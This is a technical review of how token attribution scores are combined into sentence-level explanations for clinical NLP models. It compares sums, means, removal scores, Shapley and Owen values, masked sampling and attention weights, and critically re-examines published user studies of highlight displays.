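Sentence A contains the strongest token in the note, yet its scores sum to zero. That may be correct, because "chest pain" pushed the prediction towards heart failure and "denies" pushed it back by the same amount. But "Seen with daughter", with three scores of zero, would have the same sum and the same blank background in a display. A reviewer therefore cannot tell from the display whether the denial affected the prediction.

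The absolute sum separates them, at 1.20 and 0, but it also ranks A just below B. A coder who sees both in the same strong colour may take "Denies chest pain" as evidence for heart failure. Adding unsigned token scores, such as L2 norms, always carries this risk.

It is better to add the positive and negative scores separately. Let $P$ be the sum of the positive token scores in a sentence and $N$ the total size of the negative ones:

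$$\text{signed sum} = P - N \qquad \text{absolute sum} = P + N$$

For sentence A, both $P$ and $N$ are 0.6. Displaying "+0.6 / −0.6" beside the sentence reveals the conflict and keeps the additive total.

*Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of dementia detection, uses a similar pair of measures for words that occur many times. It computes a word's mean signed score over all its occurrences, which shows direction, and its mean absolute score, which shows magnitude. If the mean signed score is near zero but the mean absolute score is high, the word pushes the model's prediction in opposite directions in different places, so a reviewer should look at each occurrence separately.

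Another approach joins a negation to the word it negates before ranking terms, so "denies pain" becomes one unit. Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith (2025) do this in *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution*, for a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. Their software lists the terms that raise the predicted risk separately from those that lower it. For a repeated term, the software keeps only the highest attribution, so the list doesn't measure the term's total effect.

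In sentence A, joining the negation only to the next word would produce "Denies chest", with a summed score of −0.3, and leave "pain" on its own with 0.3. "Pain" could then appear among the evidence for heart failure even though the patient denies having any. The joined unit needs to cover the whole negated finding.

### The effect of length

No token in C scores more than 0.02, but C outranks D by sum because it has 40 tokens. If the scores are accurate, C contributed more than the BNP result through many small effects. However, small errors in the same direction also add up. An approximation that overstates every token's score by 0.01 adds 0.40 to C and only 0.03 to D.

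The sum also depends on where the splitter puts the boundaries. If a missing full stop caused it to join C and D, the joined sentence would sum to 1.40 and rank above B. A coder would then see, at the top of the list, a long passage about discharge arrangements that ends with the BNP value.

Averaging removes the advantage of long sentences but favours short ones. D ranks first by mean largely because it has only three tokens. Adding three tokens with scores of zero would halve its mean to 0.10 without changing the sentence's net effect. Short lines such as "BNP 1,840 today" are common in clinical notes, and a ranking by mean will tend to rank them above full sentences that contribute more.

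Published methods combine token scores differently. Zafar and colleagues add them. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* averages them to link each sentence a model writes to earlier sentences. It takes the score of every token in the earlier sentence for every token in the later one, then averages all of these scores. For sentences of 13 and 10 tokens, that is 130 scores. If one drug name in the earlier sentence accounts for one word in the later one, the average dilutes that single strong score across all 130.

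This problem does not arise with fixed blocks, because sum and mean rank blocks of equal length identically. A display that ranks sentences or lines by sum should also show each one's token count, so that a reviewer can recognise a case like C.

### Records read in chunks

Many models can process only a few hundred tokens at a time, so the software divides longer records into chunks. A token's score within its chunk needs further adjustment because some chunks influence the prediction more than others.

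Morales-Sánchez, Montalvo and Martínez (2026), in *Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes*, built such a system to find patients whose hospital notes suggest a possible HIV infection. It splits each patient's record into as many as 64 overlapping chunks of 384 tokens. A language model processes each chunk separately, and a second component gives each chunk a learned weight and combines them into one representation of the patient. To score a word, the software multiplies its attention in each chunk by the weight of that chunk and adds the results:

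$$I(\text{word}) = \sum_{c} \text{Attn}(\text{word}_c) \cdot w_c$$

Suppose one word has an attention score of 0.10 in a chunk with a weight of 0.1, and another has a score of 0.04 in a chunk with a weight of 0.7. Multiplying each score by its chunk's weight gives final scores of 0.010 and 0.028. Without the weights, the first word would appear more important, even though the model gave little weight to its chunk. The adjustment matters mainly for long records. In the training data, the average patient had 409 tokens, little more than one chunk, while the longest record had 8,621.

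These scores show only magnitude. To find the direction, Morales-Sánchez and colleagues mask the word in every chunk and measure how the output changes. This is a small-scale version of the removal scores in the next section. Their system scores words, but a developer could add the weighted scores within each sentence. Where chunks overlap, the same sentence appears twice, and both copies should count towards a single sentence in the original record.

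Weighted token scores add up to the change in the output only if the output is a weighted sum of separate chunk outputs, the weights are fixed, and the token scores within each chunk are additive. The HIV system does not meet these conditions, because its weights depend on the text and attention is not additive. A developer who needs a correct total can apply integrated gradients to the whole model, including the part that combines the chunks, so that the scores account for the chunk weights.

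Rescaling the scores within each chunk causes a different problem. *FrugalPrompt* (2025), a method for shortening the text given to a language model, scores each sentence in a separate pass. With one of its attribution methods, it rescales the scores within each sentence to run from 0 to 1, then ranks the tokens of all sentences together. In the heart failure note, "pain", "overload" and "1,840" would all score 1, but so would the highest-scoring token in an irrelevant sentence. The rescaled scores are therefore a poor basis for comparing sentences in a clinical record.

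### Choosing a rule for the question

A reviewer who asks how much a sentence contributed to the prediction needs the signed sum. The scores must come from an additive method and be summed with their signs at all three steps. This sum should be the default for a display presented as accounting for the whole output. Showing the positive and negative parts separately is easy and keeps a sentence like A from appearing to have no effect.

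The mean suits a coder who has little time and wants the passages with the most evidence per word. It works best when the units have similar lengths. Otherwise the developer should set a minimum length, or join very short lines to their neighbours, before ranking.

An auditor looking for a shortcut should rank sentences by their largest absolute token score and display that token with the sign of its score. A single clinic name or stray underscore can dominate a prediction yet go unnoticed in the sum or mean of a long sentence's token scores. For BERT-type models, the results of Bastings and colleagues are a good reason to also run a separate search using the L2 norm of the gradient, but its scores should not be read as contributions.

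The absolute sum shows only where in the record tokens counted as evidence for or against the code. It can direct a reviewer to sentences with conflicting signals, but the display should not label these sentences as support for the code. None of the four rules shows what the model would have predicted without the sentence, because the token scores are calculated on individual tokens.

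## Scoring a whole sentence by removing it

Software can score a sentence by removing it from the record and running the model again. The resulting change in the model's output is the sentence's removal score. Several methods use this approach, and they can give the same sentence very different scores, especially when the record repeats information.

### Leaving out one sentence

Leave-one-out is the most direct method. For a sentence $s$ in a record $x$, the score is

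$$r_s = f(x) - f(x \setminus s)$$

where $x \setminus s$ is the record without that sentence. A positive score means that the sentence raised the output. A record with 100 sentences needs 101 runs, one on the full text and one without each sentence. The method uses only the model's outputs, so it works even if a vendor gives no access to gradients or attention weights.

For very confident predictions, the change in log-odds is a more useful score than the change in probability. Suppose that removing a sentence lowers the probability of endocarditis from 0.999 to 0.99. The difference is only 0.009, so a display would barely colour the sentence. But the odds fall from 999:1 to 99:1, a change of 2.3 in log-odds.

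As with SHAP, the developer must choose how to represent the missing text. Deleting it joins the text on either side, while replacing it with a row of mask tokens leaves a visible gap. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) uses a weight inside the model's attention that runs from 0 (token present) to 1 (token deleted). Its algorithm estimates the leave-one-out scores of all tokens together, then calculates exact scores for a few tokens whose estimates vary most. These choices can lead to different scores. With any of them, as Miok and colleagues warn, the altered text may be broken yet still produce a confident prediction.

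### Sentences as the players in SHAP

Leave-one-out tests each sentence only against an otherwise complete record, while SHAP can test it against many partial records. The Shapley formula stays the same, but the players are now sentences, so the software hides or shows each sentence as a whole.

*groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) sets out this approach for groups of features in general. Its main attraction is that it reduces computation. Putting fifty features into five groups cuts the number of computations by a factor of more than $10^{13}$. A discharge summary with 100 sentences still has $2^{100}$ subsets, so the software must sample them. If the developer scores ten sections of the record instead of individual sentences, there are only 1,024 subsets, and an exact calculation is possible.

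Zafar and colleagues sampled $2M + 2{,}048$ subsets for $M$ players. This would take 2,248 runs for 100 sentences and 4,908 for the 1,430 tokens of a median MIMIC-III summary. The 2,248 runs would also cover the sentences more thoroughly than the 4,908 would cover the tokens, and repeated calculations agree more closely when whole sentences are the players.

### Why a removal score and a summed score can differ

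Suppose a model outputs 1 for code 421.0 if a record contains all three of the tokens "MSSA", "bacteraemia" and "vegetation", and 0 otherwise. The first two tokens are in one sentence and the third is in another. The three tokens are equally necessary, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Adding these by sentence gives 2/3 to the first sentence and 1/3 to the second. Computing Shapley values for whole sentences instead gives each sentence 1/2. Leave-one-out gives each sentence a score of 1, because removing either one reduces the output from 1 to 0.

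The summed score is higher for the first sentence only because that sentence has two of the three necessary tokens. The sentence-level Shapley values are equal because the output depends on both sentences. The leave-one-out scores correctly measure the effect of removing each sentence on its own, but they add up to 2, twice the whole change in output.

Jullum and colleagues prove that summed token Shapley values match sentence-level ones when the model's output is a sum of separate terms, one for each group (here, each sentence), and the groups are statistically independent. If the software always replaces hidden text with the same mask token, the first condition is enough. Language models rarely meet it, because the effect of one sentence usually depends on others.

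Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the summed version, which also takes longer to compute. But there is a reason to prefer it for a clinical display, because a reviewer may want to know which words in the sentence mattered, and a sentence-level score doesn't show that.

### Owen values and phrases

The Owen value, an extension of the Shapley value, can provide scores at both levels. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes two steps: each group is assigned a Shapley value as if it were a single player, and that value is then divided among the group's members. In the example above, each sentence gets 1/2. "Vegetation" gets all of its sentence's 1/2, while "MSSA" and "bacteraemia" get 1/4 each. The token scores in each sentence now add up to that sentence's Shapley value.

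SHAP's software for text extends this to groups within groups. It builds a partition tree, which joins neighbouring tokens into short phrases, phrases into longer stretches, and so on up to the whole text. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, a paper on explaining image classifiers, give the calculation for a tree in which every branch $T$ divides into two parts, $T_1$ and $T_2$. For a token $i$ in $T_1$,

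$$\Omega_i(Q, T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q \cup T_2,\, T_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q,\, T_1)$$

Here $Q$ is the text already present. The calculation follows the tree down from the whole text to the token. At each fork, it computes the result with the other part fully present and again with it fully absent, then averages the two. When it reaches an undivided branch, it measures how much that branch changes the output and splits the result equally among the branch's tokens.

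For a balanced tree of depth $d$, the number of model runs grows in proportion to $4^d$. In practice, the software divides the branch with the largest total score, and repeats this until it reaches a fixed limit on runs. Tokens in a phrase may therefore have equal scores only because the software reached the limit before dividing the phrase. A branch such as "Denies chest pain", where the evidence cancels out, has a small total score and may not be divided until late in the process.

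In *Using clinical notes to identify children with speech-language delay*, Shu, Fannin and colleagues (2026) used this method to find influential phrases. They trained BioClinicalBERT on notes from 1,733 children with a coded delay and 1,733 matched children without one. They took scores directly from the branches of the partition tree, so a phrase could have any length. "Expressive speech delay", "speech delay" and "expressive speech" had the highest average scores. These phrases overlap, so their scores should not be added.

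Shu and colleagues conclude that clinically relevant reasoning drives the model's decisions. The phrases are plausible, but an average over many notes cannot show why the model flagged a particular child. This matters because 345 of the 725 visits the model flagged in a later test had no diagnosis code for the delay, and a reviewer would want to check those one by one.

### When two sentences state the same diagnosis

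Suppose "infective endocarditis" appears in two sentences of a summary, one in the account of the hospital stay and one in the list of diagnoses. The model outputs 1 if at least one of these sentences is present and 0 if neither is.

Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least one of two sentences is present and 0 when neither is. Leave-one-out gives each sentence a score of 0, because removing it alone leaves the output at 1. The Shapley value gives each sentence 0.5, because it averages over both orders of adding them, and the sentence added first raises the output by 1 while the second adds nothing.

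A third method repeatedly hides each sentence at random with probability $P$. A sentence's score is the average output when it is present minus the average when it is hidden. If the first sentence is present, the output is always 1. If it is hidden, the output falls to 0 only when the second is hidden too, so the average is $1 - P$. The score is therefore $1 - (1 - P) = P$.

Now suppose the model needs both sentences. Leave-one-out gives each a score of 1, and the Shapley value is again 0.5. With random masking, the average output is $1 - P$ when the first sentence is present and 0 when it is hidden, so the score is $1 - P$.

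| Method | Either sentence suffices | The model needs both |
|---|---:|---:|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Random masking | $P$ | $1 - P$ |
| Random masking with $P = 0.1$ | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The Shapley value does not distinguish between these two situations. Leave-one-out separates them completely, but a coder who sees a score of 0 beside "infective endocarditis" may think the model did not use the diagnosis. Random masking with a small $P$ behaves much like leave-one-out.

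More copies make the problem worse. With three copies, any of which suffices, the Shapley value is 1/3 each and random masking gives each $P^2$, or 0.01 when $P$ is 0.1. The Owen value depends on where the copies are in the partition tree. If two are neighbours and the third is on another branch, the neighbours get 1/4 each and the third gets 1/2, although all three have the same wording.

A label such as "SHAP" is not always enough to identify which calculation the software performed. *BottleHumor* (2025), a study of how models explain jokes, uses "Shapley value" for the difference between the average result with a sentence and the average without it. If the software hides each sentence half the time, this difference is the correct Shapley value for two copies of a sentence, but for three copies it is 0.25 instead of 0.33.

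Clinical records contain so much copied text that a diagnosis may well appear several times. Some models are also designed so that one mention is enough. The speech-delay model, for example, divides a long note into chunks and keeps only the highest chunk score. If two chunks each contain "speech delay" and score equally, removing the phrase from one of them does not change the note's score.

Zero scores can also lead software to the wrong conclusion. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) applies leave-one-out to models that write answers, measuring how far the log-probability of the answer falls when a passage is removed. If no passage has a positive score, its procedure attributes the answer to knowledge from training. If two identical passages support the answer, neither would have a positive score, and the procedure would wrongly attribute the answer to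 training.

The simplest remedy is to remove all the copies together. In the first example, leave-one-out then gives the pair a score of 1. The protocol *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome* plans a similar test for a whole model. The team will mask every explicit mention of this connective-tissue disorder, along with closely related terms, and measure how much worse the model performs. In a single record, software can easily find exact copies, but it may not recognize "vegetation on the mitral valve" as a second statement of endocarditis.

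Some evidence suggests that Shapley values rank medical facts better than leave-one-out. *ProMed* (2025) added irrelevant facts, such as a patient's zodiac sign, to 100 cases from medical examination questions. Shapley values scored 96% and leave-one-out 80% on recall for the top-ranked fact, which measures how well each method found the clinically relevant facts. But the test measures clinical relevance, and a faithful score should be high for a zodiac sign if the model used it. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which selects passages for a language model to read, found leave-one-out reasonable when computing power is limited, but less accurate and robust. A clinical team that can run the model only a few times could start with leave-one-out, grouping the copies first.

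### The Masked Sampling Procedure

Stremmel and colleagues developed a form of random masking for long medical records, the Masked Sampling Procedure. It works on fixed blocks of tokens, though they note that a block could also be a sentence or a paragraph. The steps are:

1. Divide the record into blocks of ten tokens and run the model on the full text.
2. Hide each block with probability $P$ by replacing its tokens with mask tokens.
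3. Run the model again, and record which blocks were hidden and how far the probability of each diagnosis fell.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, starting from the full text each time.
5. For each block, subtract the average fall when the block was visible from the average fall when it was hidden.
6. List the blocks with the largest differences for each diagnosis.

The median discharge summary has 143 blocks, so with $P = 0.1$ each run hides about 14 of them, and a thousand runs hide each block about 100 times. In one summary, hiding the block "consulted amiodarone was held rhythm slowly began to recover she" lowered the predicted probability of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, by 0.186. Doctors use amiodarone mostly for that condition.

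Because the masks are random, a block may look important by chance. The significance test repeatedly samples, with replacement, from the falls in the runs where the block was hidden, and compares each sample's average with the mean fall over all runs. If the block is no more important than others, many of these averages should lie below that mean, and the p-value should be the share that do. The published pseudocode counts the averages above the mean instead. That would give an influential block a p-value near 1, so the inequality is probably a misprint.

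A small p-value means that the block's effect on the model is unlikely to be noise. It does not mean that the effect is large or that the text is medically relevant. For each diagnosis, about seven of the 143 blocks would pass a threshold of 0.05 by chance, so a display that relies on the test should correct for the number of blocks.

The number of runs is $J/P$, where $J$ is how often each block should be hidden on average. This number doesn't depend on the length of the record, although each run takes longer on a longer record. Stremmel and colleagues compared their Masked Sampling Procedure with Sampling and Occlusion, an earlier method that hides one block at a time and repeatedly replaces the words around it with alternatives from a language model. On 20 discharge summaries, Sampling and Occlusion took an average of 17.81 hours per summary. The Masked Sampling Procedure took 0.89 hours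 with $P = 0.1$ and 0.18 hours with $P = 0.5$.

The paper's headline claim of "up to 100× faster" refers to $P = 0.5$. The clinicians in the main review saw results for $P = 0.1$, which was about 20 times faster. The faster setting also seems to find useful text less often. In a preliminary check, one clinician judged 35 of 117 blocks informative with $P = 0.1$, 26 with $P = 0.5$, and 6 when the blocks were random.

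Even 0.89 hours (53 minutes) per record is too long for a coder to wait. Plain leave-one-out would need only 144 runs for the median summary, compared with 1,000 for the Masked Sampling Procedure. It needs more runs only above about 10,000 tokens, and fewer than a quarter of the Optum charts are that long. A developer therefore needs a reason other than speed to choose random masking for ordinary discharge summaries.

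One such reason is that random masking can also score pairs of blocks, which takes 10,000 runs with $P = 0.1$. Stremmel and colleagues looked for pairs whose joint score exceeded the sum of their separate scores. The median distance between the blocks in these pairs was 490 tokens, which they took as a sign that the model combines information from distant parts of a summary. Copied text could also explain these distant pairs. When either of two sentences suffices, hiding both lowers the output by 1, while their separate scores with $P = 0.1$ add up to only 0.2. Looking for high joint scores may therefore be a good way to find repeated evidence that single scores understate.

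### What the clinicians found

For the main review, two clinicians each received 400 blocks from each method. Each block came with a diagnosis but not the name of the method. The blocks from the two explanation methods were among the five ranked highest for their diagnosis. The clinicians independently judged whether each block was informative for making that diagnosis.

| Method | Informative, reviewer 1 | Informative, reviewer 2 |
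|---|---:|---:|
| Masked Sampling Procedure | 72 of 400 (18.0%) | 75 of 400 (18.8%) |
| Sampling and Occlusion | 41 of 400 (10.3%) | 45 of 400 (11.3%) |
| Random blocks | 7 of 400 (1.8%) | 10 of 400 (2.5%) |

The clinicians agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Both methods clearly did better than random selection. The Masked Sampling Procedure found about 1.7 times as many informative blocks as the other method, but the team ran the two methods on different sets of 20 summaries, so differences between the summaries may explain part of the gap. The reported significance tests also assume the blocks are independent, although many came from the same summary.

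The clinicians found about four in five of the procedure's top blocks uninformative. Some blocks may have contained too little text to judge. The procedure may have ranked others too high, particularly if the model relied on only one or two passages and the list still had to contain five. Or the model may really have used text with no medical bearing on the diagnosis.

The review cannot distinguish between these explanations because the clinicians judged plausibility. A program that searched for the name of each diagnosis might do well on the same task without examining the model. A faithful method that revealed the infusion-clinic shortcut would score lower for doing so.

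### Sentence weights inside the model

A developer can also build a model that weights each sentence as part of its prediction, instead of testing a finished model from outside. *Explainable Clinical Decision Support from Text* (Feng, Shaib and Rudzicz, 2020) describes a model of this kind that predicts sepsis (an extreme inflammatory response to infection) and death in intensive care.

Their model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. A further component, a transformer, updates each list using information from the other sentences. A small network then gives each sentence a weight $a_i$, with all the weights adding up to 1, and the model combines the sentences into a single representation of the patient:

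$$p = \sum_i a_i h_i$$

Here $h_i$ is the updated list for sentence $i$, and the final prediction depends only on $p$. The display shows sentences with above-average weight, up to about a tenth of the text and at most about 20 sentences. To limit repetition, Feng and colleagues also removed sentences that had appeared in a patient's earlier notes before running the model.

A physician read the sentences one at a time and predicted whether the patient had died. The physician was right in 82.7% of 255 cases after about four sentences, with 96.3% for survivors and 69.2% for patients who died. In a separate test, a physician rated 72.2% of the sentences for the mortality model as helpful in explaining the prediction. Both tests used only cases that the model had predicted correctly, so they provide little evidence about whether the weights would help someone notice a mistake.

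The physician's success also shows only that the chosen sentences contain useful information about the patient, not that the weights measure what the model used. As with attention weights on tokens, each $h_i$ already contains information from elsewhere in the record, so a sentence may receive a high weight because of its neighbours. The weights also cannot show evidence against the outcome.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge the dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that it does not, because attention weights in the models they studied did not correlate with other measures of importance, and very different weights could leave the prediction unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that models trained to have such alternative weights predicted less well. Feng and colleagues hold that attention gives plausible reasons for practical use,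 even if it doesn't fully represent the model's behaviour. That may be enough for a tool that helps a clinician find relevant passages. An auditor who wants to know what caused a prediction should remove the highly weighted sentences and check whether the output changes.

*A Sentence Classification–Based Medical Status Extraction Pipeline for Electronic Health Records* describes a more recent design that avoids weights by classifying individual sentences for facts such as smoking and diabetes, and it reports high accuracy across different kinds of document. When a label comes from a single sentence, the reviewer can read that sentence, and the software doesn't have to divide credit among sentences. But a model that classifies one sentence at a time cannot combine evidence across sentences, so it could miss endocarditis when the positive blood cultures are in one sentence and the vegetation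 is in another.

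## Whether grouped explanations are easier to use

A sentence score is useful only if the display built from it helps someone review the record. In 2021, Zafar and colleagues compared token and sentence highlights with crowd workers who read film reviews and Wikipedia articles. Later studies have involved clinicians but mostly asked which explanations they liked.

### Token and sentence highlights compared

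The workers decided whether a film review was positive or negative, or whether a Wikipedia article was promotional or neutral in tone. Each worker judged 50 texts with either no highlights, highlighted tokens or highlighted sentences. The highlights came from BERT models that classified 92% of the reviews and 94% of the articles correctly. Zafar and colleagues scored the workers against the true labels, because people often label texts with a model's help and have to notice when it is wrong.

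Highlights covered 10% of the text in both conditions. For the token condition, the team joined subwords into whole words and averaged their scores. For the sentence condition, they cut a sentence short if it went over the 10% limit. The average review has 232 words in 10 sentences, so the limit left room for about one sentence.

| Text | Highlights | Judgements | Accuracy | Mean time (s) | Information transfer rate |
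|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Film reviews | None | 750 | 0.87 | 2,111 | 0.009 |
| Film reviews | Tokens | 650 | 0.80 | 2,084 | 0.005 |
| Film reviews | Sentences | 750 | 0.84 | 2,104 | 0.009 |
| Wikipedia articles | None | 600 | 0.62 | 2,292 | 0.0014 |
| Wikipedia articles | Tokens | 600 | 0.61 | 3,134 | 0.0007 |
| Wikipedia articles | Sentences | 750 | 0.65 | 2,047 | 0.0018 |

The times appear to cover a full set of 50 texts. The information transfer rate measures how much information the answers give about the true labels per second, so it rises when workers are more accurate or faster.

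Workers did better with sentence highlights than with token highlights on both tasks. On the reviews, though, they did best with no highlights, and the three groups took almost the same time. On the articles, workers with sentence highlights were the most accurate and took about 34 minutes, compared with 52 minutes with token highlights and 38 with none.

The advantage of sentences over tokens was not statistically significant in Zafar and colleagues' tests, although they call it significant. They had lowered the threshold from 0.05 to 0.017 to allow for several comparisons, and the difference in accuracy between tokens and sentences had a p-value of 0.03 on the reviews and 0.10 on the articles. On the articles, the test across all three conditions was not significant either (p = 0.19).

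The paper reports no test for the difference in time spent on the articles, though that difference looks more impressive. The standard deviations were 1,645 seconds for tokens and 1,146 for sentences. If these describe the spread between workers, the t-statistic is about 1.9, below the value of about 2.1 required for significance at the 0.05 level, even without correction.

The effective sample was also smaller than the number of judgements. The 2,150 judgements on reviews came from 43 sets of 50, and the 1,950 on articles from 39. The tests treat every judgement as independent, but one careless worker affects 50 of them. The token group for reviews had only 13 sets, so a single worker who guessed at random would lower its accuracy by about two percentage points, half the gap between tokens and sentences. Even if the judgements were independent, a study would need about 1,440 per group for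 an 80% chance of detecting a difference between accuracies of 0.80 and 0.84 at the usual 0.05 threshold.

The clearest result is that token highlights reduced accuracy on the easier task, the reviews, from 0.87 without highlights to 0.80. This drop accounts for most of the difference across the three conditions, which was significant (p = 0.001). Zafar and colleagues suggest that highlights may help only when a task is hard. The articles were certainly hard. In the full dataset, 71% of them belonged to the larger class, so if the survey had the same balance, a worker who always chose that class would have beaten all three groups.

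Zafar and colleagues left their medical abstracts out of the human study because the terminology would have required expert readers. The results are therefore weak evidence about coders. A crowd worker can read a whole film review in under a minute, and the reviewer's opinion usually shows in many of its sentences. A discharge summary takes much longer to read, and the evidence for a code may be in one line. Good highlights could save a coder more time than they saved the crowd workers, but poor ones could draw her attention away from the only line containing the evidence.

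### Whether the same sentences appear again

A coder who opens the same case twice should see the same highlights. SHAP doesn't guarantee this on long text because it samples randomly. Zafar and colleagues ran it ten times on each text and compared the highest-ranked quarter of the units between runs. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that share no units.

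The next table shows the median overlap for sentences minus the median overlap for tokens, in percentage points. Each range covers four trained models. "Direct" means SHAP hid whole sentences, and "summed" means the software added up token scores.

| Text | Average number of sentences | Direct | Summed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Film reviews | 10 | +62 to +67 | −5 to 0 |
| Medical abstracts | 8 | +25 to +65 | −2 to +13 |
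| Wikipedia articles | 117 | +12 to +36 | −17 to +8 |

Scoring sentences directly made the results more stable in all twelve comparisons. Sentence scores made by summing token scores were less stable than the token scores in eight of the twelve. A display that sums token scores may therefore look simpler than a token display but change more from one run to the next.

Part of the gain from direct scoring comes from the short texts. Eight sentences have only 256 subsets, and the software drew more than 2,000 samples, so it covered nearly all of them. It can't do this for a 100-sentence discharge summary. The Wikipedia articles are a better guide to such a record, and the gain was smaller on them.

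Overlap is also a crude measure when there are few units. In an eight-sentence abstract, the top quarter is two sentences, so if the second- and third-ranked sentences swap places, overlap drops from 1 to 1/3. The same abstract has about 184 words, so the top quarter is 46 words, and swapping the 46th- and 47th-ranked words only lowers overlap to 0.96.

Chance matters too. Suppose that someone picks two of eight sentences at random, then does so again. There are 28 possible pairs, so the probability of picking the same pair twice is

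$$\frac{1}{\binom{8}{2}} = \frac{1}{28} \approx 4\%$$

For the two picks to have nothing in common, the second pair must come from the six sentences left over:

$$\frac{\binom{6}{2}}{\binom{8}{2}} = \frac{15}{28} \approx 54\%$$

In the other 12 of the 28 cases, the picks share one sentence. When each pick is 46 of 184 words, the chance that two picks are identical is below one in a million, and so is the chance that they have no words in common.

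These figures affect how to read two further tests. In one, Zafar and colleagues trained a model twice from different random starting points and compared the explanations. High overlap is good in this test because the two models make nearly the same predictions. For BERT on film reviews, the top sentences were identical in 53% of cases, while the top tokens were never identical. Chance would produce identical sentences in only 1% to 2% of ten-sentence reviews, so it doesn't explain the sentence agreement. Identical sets of tokens, however, were always unlikely.

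The advantage disappeared on long text. When SHAP scored sentences directly on the Wikipedia articles, agreement was 4 to 25 points lower for sentences than for tokens across all four models. A hospital that retrains its model on long records may therefore find that the top sentences change more than the top tokens.

The other test compared explanations from a trained model with those from a model whose upper layers had random weights. Low overlap is good here, because an explanation should depend on what the model has learned. For BERT on film reviews, the two models' top sentences did not overlap at all in 49% of cases, compared with 8% for top tokens. Zafar and colleagues count this in favour of sentences. But two random sets of two sentences from a ten-sentence review would share none 62% of the time, and two random sets of three would share none 29% of the time.

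On the medical abstracts, random picks would give a median overlap of 0 for sentences and about 0.14 for tokens, a difference (sentences minus tokens) of about −14 points. The four models showed differences of −5, +2, −14 and −17 points, so this test gives little reason to prefer sentences. With integrated gradients, the result favoured tokens in ten of twelve comparisons.

Zafar and colleagues also removed units from each text, starting with the highest-ranked, until the prediction changed. For BERT on the medical abstracts, this meant removing 25% of the text when the units were tokens, 55% when they were sentences scored directly, and 62% when they were sentences scored by summing token scores. Some of the gap is unavoidable, since removing a sentence also removes words that had no effect. Still, the sentence display helped workers more but was less precise about which text the prediction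 depended on.

### How much text to highlight

Larger units usually show the reader more words, so a comparison of units can easily confuse the effect of the unit with the effect of the amount of text. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, tested the amount separately. They showed 110 crowd workers only extracts from 100 film reviews and asked them to guess whether each review was positive. The extracts contained 10% to 50% of the words. Some came from a model trained to select the words it needed, and others were random.

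When extracts contained 10% of the text, workers were right 61% of the time with the model's extracts and 63% with random ones. The model's extracts did better than random ones at greater lengths, and the benefit of adding more text began to level off at about 40%. Shen and colleagues conclude that the shortest explanation is not the easiest to understand. They give the example of a model that picks out "life-affirming" but leaves out the "not" before it.

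A coder, by contrast, can open the full record, so the highlight doesn't have to make sense on its own. Highlighting 40% of a median-length discharge summary, about 570 subwords, would also be unhelpful.

*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) asked eight people to check a language model's answers against passages from the source documents. The participants found large passages hard to interpret, even when the passages contained nothing unnecessary. They often went back to keyword search when they had no passage or an inadequate one. A coder given a poor highlight would probably also go back to keyword search.

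Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE*, argue that clinicians need phrases rather than sentences, because a whole sentence still has to be searched for the dose or event rate that supports a claim. They had eleven language models summarise abstracts of melanoma trials and mark the supporting sentences and phrases. To estimate the reading saved, they compared the length of the correctly marked phrases with that of the sentences containing them:

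$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{tokens in the phrases}}{\text{tokens in their sentences}}$$

The average reduction ranged from 53% to 71% across models. But Chu and colleagues did not time any clinicians, and the formula assumes that a reader looks only at the marked words, without checking for nearby negations. They note that the measure also improves when a model marks too little. Even the model that found the most phrases missed about a fifth of those the annotators had marked.

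The evidence that supporting text of some kind saves time is better. In *Honest Students from Untrusted Teachers* (2022), raters judged whether a system had answered questions correctly. Without supporting text, the median task took 322 seconds. Extracts from the source cut this by 21 seconds, and extracts with notes added to make them clear out of context cut it by 36. Plain extracts also raised the odds of a correct judgement by about 27%, and those with notes raised them by about 17%. The raters were not clinicians, and the study did not compare sentences with smaller units.

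### What clinicians prefer

Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the closest comparison with clinicians, using *CHiRPE*, a system that predicts a young person's risk of psychosis from an interview. A language model rewrites each part of the transcript as a short summary, and a BERT-type model classifies the summaries. Twenty-eight psychiatrists, psychologists and research assistants rated seven ways of presenting the SHAP scores on a scale from 1 (not interpretable) to 5 (very interpretable).

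| Explanation | Mean rating |
|---|---:|
| Bar chart of the top words | 2.18 |
| Heatmap of token scores | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| Most influential sentence | 4.25 |
| One short narrative | 4.08 |
| Symptom chart with one narrative | 4.32 |
| Several narratives | 4.21 |

The sentence format scored far higher than the heatmap and the word chart, and both differences were significant. It did not differ significantly from any of the formats with narratives. These ratings support sentences much more strongly than the crowd workers' results do, but only for how they look. Fong and colleagues collected the ratings in a ten-minute questionnaire and did not measure whether anyone made better or faster decisions.

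Besides the size of the unit, the formats differed in length and labeling. The heatmap could cover an entire transcript, while the sentence appeared alone under the name of a symptom, such as "Ideas of Guilt". Clinicians may have liked the heading and the brevity as much as the sentence format. The questionnaire also described the system as "very exciting" and more than 90% accurate, which may have raised ratings overall.

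The highlighted sentence came from the rewritten summary, not the patient's own words. One expert was unsure whether the system had received the full transcript or only a summary. An auditor would need to know this, because an error in the rewriting could produce both the prediction and a clear, convincing sentence supporting it. The narratives add another step because another language model wrote them. An automatic check found that 6.76% of their statements contradicted the source, yet clinicians rated the narratives about as highly as the highlighted sentence.

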